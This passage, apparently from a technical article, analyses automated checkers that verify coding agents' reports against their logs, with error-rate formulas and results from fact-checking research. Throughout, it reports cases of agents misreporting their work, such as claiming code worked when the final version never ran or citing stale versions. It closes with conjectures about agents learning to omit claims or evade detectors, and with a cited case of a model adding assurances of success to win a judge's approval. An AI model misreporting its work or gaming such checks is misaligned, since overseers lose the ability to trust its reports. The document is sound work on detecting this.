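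If errors are independent, a report with $n$ true claims has at least one false "unsupported" verdict with probability $1-(1-e)^n$, which is 80% for the 12 claims in the invented report. In practice, errors are likely to cluster, because several claims may depend on the same test output. The average would still be about 1.5 false verdicts per report, but fewer reports would contain any.

The developer also needs to know how many "unsupported" verdicts, or flags, are wrong. If a share $t$ of all claims is true and the checker flags a share $d$ of the false ones, the share of wrong flags is

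$$w = \frac{te}{te + (1-t)d}.$$

Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true and the checker flags 95% of the false ones. On average, it flags 9.5 false claims and 11.4 true ones, so about 55% of its flags are wrong. Only retrieval changes in the next table.

| Retrieval finds the evidence | True claims marked "unsupported" | Chance of at least one in 12 true claims | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
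| 80% | 22.4% | 95% | 68% |
| 90% | 12.7% | 80% | 55% |
| 95% | 7.9% | 63% | 43% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 38% | 27% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 31% | 22% |

Even with perfect retrieval, more than a fifth of the flags are wrong, because true claims outnumber false ones nine to one.

### False alarms and misses on real reports

Yang and colleagues studied coding agents' reports and measured how well a detector finds unfaithful claims. Their detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra and looks for 11 patterns of misreporting that they had found in earlier cases. They compared it with a baseline in which the same model could read and search the same logs but received only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims (484 unfaithful and 1,872 faithful) from 409 reports. The published precision and recall imply the following counts.

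| Method | Flags | False alarms | Unfaithful claims missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 463 | 42 | 63 | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Baseline | 367 | 78 | 195 | 78.7% | 59.7% |

FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful claims, compared with 12.7% in the example. At a 2.2% rate, a report of 12 true claims would still have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm. Only 9% of its flags were wrong, partly because false or unsupported claims were twice as common in this sample as in the example.

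The baseline's main weakness was that it missed problems. In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded the next page only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this discrepancy and the baseline did not.

The 2.2% may understate the risk on very long logs. Yang and colleagues left out claims whose evidence was unavailable or inconclusive, and a checker is especially likely to mark such claims "unsupported". They also counted a claim as passed if the detector did not flag it, so the detector never had to produce evidence for the claims it passed. A checker that requires a supporting passage for every claim has more chances to fail.

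### Claims that need several passages

If a claim needs $m$ passages and retrieval finds each with probability $r$, independently of the others, the error rate becomes

$$e_m = 1 - r^m a.$$

At the same rates as before, the checker marks 12.7% of true claims "unsupported" if they need one passage, 21.4% if they need two and 29.3% if they need three. The latency claim in the invented run needs two passages if each chunk keeps a command with its output. If the program separates commands from their outputs, the claim needs four passages and the error rate rises from 21.4% to 36.4%.

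The real rate may be lower because the passages are often related. One search for the benchmark's name may return both latency measurements, and then the claim is hardly riskier than one that needs a single passage. Once a checker finds one measurement, searching for every other use of the same command can help it find the other.

Scoring rules can compound these errors. In DynaRev, a benchmark of web agents by Zhang and colleagues, an agent passes a task only if it satisfies every requirement, and tasks average about seven requirements. If a checker wrongly rejected each satisfied requirement 12.7% of the time, an agent that did everything right would pass only 39% of tasks with seven requirements.

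### Missing a later event

A retrieval miss can also make a false claim look true. Suppose the agent in the invented run had edited the source code again at step 3,990. The test output at step 3,980 would still show 212 passes, but for an older version of the code. If retrieval finds the test run 90% of the time and misses the later edit 10% of the time, and the judge accepts the test run as support 97% of the time, the checker will accept the false claim 8.7% of the time.

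Agents do make claims like this. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project). The agent had pushed the fix to the right branch, but the project had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found similar cases when coding agents were asked to build and improve other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. GPT-5.5 described improvements it had made to a script in round 4, but the submitted version came from round 3 and had none of them.

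In each case, a search for support would find work that the agent really did. The checker therefore has to keep searching from the supporting event to the end of the log for later edits, failures or version changes. If the log includes a hash of each file version, a program can compare the version the agent tested with the one it delivered.

### Claims that something never happened

A checker that requires a supporting passage will return "unsupported" for every true claim of absence, such as the one about the migrations folder, but if it accepts any empty search as support, it will approve false ones.

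How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to find a change. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the agent changed the folder, and $d$ the probability that the search would have found such a change. After an empty search, the probability of a change is

$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. If the search looks only for the folder's name and would catch 30% of changes, an empty result lowers the probability to 7.2%. If the search would catch 90% of changes, an empty result lowers it to 1.1%. An empty result lowers it to zero only if the search would catch every change.

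This is why SAURON does not treat an empty search as proof. Sanayei and colleagues also require the check to cover everything the claim covers. For example, a complete list of tool calls can show that the agent never used a certain tool, but not that it never did the same thing with another one.

A checker can apply this rule by stating the scope in its verdict. For the migrations folder, the scope includes the files, steps, agents and ways of making a change. If the recorder hashed the files before and after every shell command, the checker can report that no file in the folder changed during steps 1 to 4,000, including during work by subagents. If the checker examined only calls to the edit tool, it should report that it found no changes in those calls and did not examine the shell commands.

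Refuting such a claim is much easier than confirming it. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two practice tasks had scored zero in every round. Its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them, and either score was enough to refute the claim. If the report had been true, the checker would have needed the scores from every round to confirm it.

### Three verdict policies

A checker also needs a policy for claims that it cannot settle. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provides an early model in its "not enough info" label. Annotators wrote the dataset's 185,445 short claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and were to choose the last label if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle it.

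When a program retrieves five sentences from Wikipedia and returns "not enough info", the result shows only that those five sentences do not settle the claim. The program gives the same label to a claim that nothing in Wikipedia can settle and to one whose evidence it missed.

The annotators sometimes missed evidence too. Thorne and colleagues compared them with experts who searched all of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit. The annotators had found 72.4% of the evidence that the experts found. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a later competition in which the organisers annotated any new evidence that the competing systems retrieved and added it to the test set. A benchmark for log checkers would need a similar correction, because a checker may find evidence that the annotators overlooked.

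SAURON's default of "unmet" is stricter, but it comes with a mark showing that evidence is missing, and the judge is instructed to explain what is missing in a note for human reviewers. The mark distinguishes a failed search from a failed task, but it is useless if the developer's scoring program reads only "met" and "unmet".

*AgentSWE* has the most lenient policy. Wang and colleagues counted an agent's final report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it. They found contradictions in nine of 61 reports. All nine were among the 40 that claimed completion; the other 21 admitted partial completion or failure. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they examined. Their rate may be higher partly because they also counted claims that went further than the evidence, but the agents and tasks differed too.

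The table shows how each policy treats three kinds of claim.

| Policy | True, but the evidence was missed | False, with no trace in the log | False, with a contradiction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Not enough info | Not enough info | Refuted |
| SAURON | Unmet, evidence missing | Unmet, evidence missing | Unmet |
| *AgentSWE* | No penalty | No penalty | Unsupported |

The policy in *AgentSWE* protects true claims from retrieval misses, but it could also let an agent claim work it never did. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by treating a claim as contradicted when the full record contained no trace of the claimed work. Four of the nine contradicted reports said that code worked or that the agent had verified it, but the record showed that the final version of the code had never run.

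The safest choice for a log checker is to keep "contradicted" and "unsupported" separate and to record which of the four reasons for an empty search may apply. A developer can merge these categories later but can't recover them if the checker stored only a pass or a fail.

### Testing the judge with hand-picked evidence

When a checker wrongly marks a claim "unsupported", a developer can find out which part failed by giving the judge the right evidence directly. The test has five steps:

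1. A person finds the passages in the log that support the claim.
2. The developer looks for those passages in the judge's original prompt.
3. The judge answers the original prompt again, which shows whether its verdict changes by chance.
4. The judge answers a new prompt with only the hand-picked passages.
5. If the program applies rules to the judge's answer, the developer compares the verdict before and after them.

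If the judge didn't have the relevant passages and accepts the claim once it does, retrieval was at fault. If it still rejects the claim, the problem is the judge or the rules. In the example, the checker would mark 127 of 1,000 true claims as unsupported, 100 of them because retrieval missed the evidence. The judge would accept about 97 of those 100 if given the right passages.

Hand-picked evidence makes the judge's task easier than usual because the prompt contains no distractors. A judge might accept the final test run when it is the only run in the prompt, but miss it among 46 similar ones. Running the judge again on a prompt that combines the hand-picked passages with the ones originally retrieved would show whether this happens.

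Thorne and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2018. Their best system labelled 52.1% of claims correctly using the sentences it retrieved, and 80.8% using the annotators' sentences. Retrieval was also the main problem in the 961 outputs they examined that had a wrong label or wrong evidence. In 58% of these, the system had found no correct evidence. In 14%, it had found suitable evidence but chosen the wrong label.

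The opposite happened in an experiment reported in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged the claims. The researchers first searched small collections that contained little besides the annotated evidence. One search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

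The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The judge's prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33, and the program's rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

One claim was that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted this, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule detected the inconsistency and replaced the verdict with "not enough information". Another rule, meant to check who had said what, ran on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated the noun "states" as a verb of speaking.

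The rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten changes removed a correct verdict, five produced a correct abstention, and nine did not affect the score. A log checker with similar safeguards should therefore save the judge's original verdict, because the final one would wrongly suggest that the search had failed.

Using a larger model as the judge did not reliably solve the problem. When ten models read identical evidence, they gave a verdict of "not enough information" on between 8% and 38% of the supported or refuted claims, depending on the model. The 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest share, lower than models from the same family with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence in this test was complete, so some of these verdicts may have been correct.

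They then repeated the main experiment with full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. False "not enough information" verdicts explain almost none of the loss on FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the two Wikipedia sets. The system did about as well as before on claims that had evidence, although complete evidence reached the judge for 109 of these claims, down from 127. It did much worse on claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough info". It now found related pages for them, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict anyway.

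The formula $e = 1 - ra$ assumes that a judge never accepts a claim without the evidence, which is not always true. Other passages may support the claim equally well, or the judge may guess. Retrieving more text can also replace false "unsupported" verdicts with false "supported" ones, so a developer has to measure both.

### Searching again and abstaining

An obvious remedy is to search again with different words before returning "unsupported". If the second search finds missed evidence with probability $s$, overall retrieval improves to

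$$r' = r + (1-r)s.$$

In the example, a second, independent search that was as good as the first would raise retrieval from 90% to 99% and reduce false "unsupported" verdicts from 12.7% to 4.0%. If it found only half of the missed evidence, the rate would be 7.9%. If it failed for the same reason as the first, the rate would stay at 12.7%. The new search terms should therefore come from the log. To look for "the flaky cache test", for instance, the checker could list every test with "cache" in its name and search for each one.

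A second attempt also gives false claims another chance to pass. *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing generated claims to their sources, lets the developer set how many consecutive "Not Fully Supported" verdicts end the check. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing each time, two independent attempts raise that chance to 9.8%.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested three ways of searching further. The first asked the model whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, searched for the missing fact. The second had the model write up to three questions about the claim, search for each, and follow up on those still unanswered. The third let an agent choose its own searches. The table gives percent accuracy on the full collections.

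| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | About 1 |
| One search, experiment repeated | 66.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 | About 1 |
| Search for the missing fact | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Search for several questions | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Agent chooses the searches | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7 to 10.9 |

Most differences between methods were no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. With about 100 claims per dataset, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In a later run with less random variation, searching for the missing fact gained one to four points.

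The agent also lost evidence it had found. On the two Wikipedia datasets, it came across complete evidence for 98 claims but gave the judge complete evidence for only 85. A checker that searches repeatedly should keep every relevant passage instead of choosing a new set each time.

These results come from Wikipedia and web pages, where one search often finds enough evidence. A second search may help more with long agent logs. Raj and colleagues found that sending Opus 4.8 back to read files it had not read improved its diagnosis of failed runs, except on the largest records.

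Abstaining limits the harm from a retrieval miss, though it doesn't recover any evidence. The checker passes the claim to a person, with a list of the searches it ran and the parts of the log it didn't read, instead of counting the claim against the agent. In the example with 100 claims, the person would examine about 21 flagged claims and clear about 11.

The judge can't be relied on alone to decide when to abstain. In experiments by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge abstained too often when it had complete evidence and too rarely when it had only related pages. A checker can also follow simple rules, such as abstaining whenever a search reaches its limit or an output is incomplete. It should report timeouts and malformed answers separately, because they are faults in the checker and not evidence about the agent.

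### Reports that cite their evidence

An agent could save the checker most of the search by citing the event number of the evidence for each claim. For example, "All 212 tests pass (event 8,042)" directs the checker to the right output among 47 similar ones. If the citations were always correct and complete, the checker would no longer miss evidence for true claims, and the rate of false "unsupported" verdicts in the example would fall from 12.7% to 3%.

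Yang and colleagues propose that a report include the version each claim is about, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything the agent has not checked. For the plugin that hung after a successful test with a mock client, a faithful report would give that test result and add that startup in the real program was still unchecked. They have not tested how such reports affect readers.

An agent can cite event numbers only if the agent program shows them to it, and it may lose them during compaction. It may also cite the wrong number for a true claim, so the checker should fall back on an ordinary search when a citation fails.

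A more serious problem is that the agent chooses what to cite. It could cite a test run with 212 passes and omit a later failure, or cite a latency measurement taken under a lighter load. Each cited event would be real, and a judge that read only those events would accept the claim.

The checker should therefore use a citation to find the supporting evidence, then search independently for evidence against the claim. It can check the tests by looking for later runs of the same command and later changes to the code. It can check the latency by comparing the two benchmark commands and looking for other measurements. This takes more work than reading only the cited event, but the citation gives the checker an exact command and a starting point.

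### What false verdicts could teach an agent

False "unsupported" verdicts could do lasting harm if a developer uses them to train an agent. Suppose the agent gains one point for each supported claim, loses three for each unsupported one and gets nothing for leaving a claim out. At the error rates above, a true claim that needs one passage earns on average 0.49 points, one that needs two earns 0.14, and one that needs three loses 0.17. The agent would score best by leaving out true claims that need three passages.

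It is conjecture that training would make an agent do this. Yang and colleagues similarly worry that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, did not have it. An accurate correction would keep the other six and mention the exception. Withdrawing the whole claim would also avoid the error, but would tell the user less about what the agent had done.

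One proposed test for a scoring system uses three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get full credit for reporting.

Yang and colleagues also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it. This is also conjecture, but they cite a related result in which a model that simulated tool outputs learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate. They have not tested whether feedback from a detector would make an agent's reports more faithful without reducing its progress on the task.
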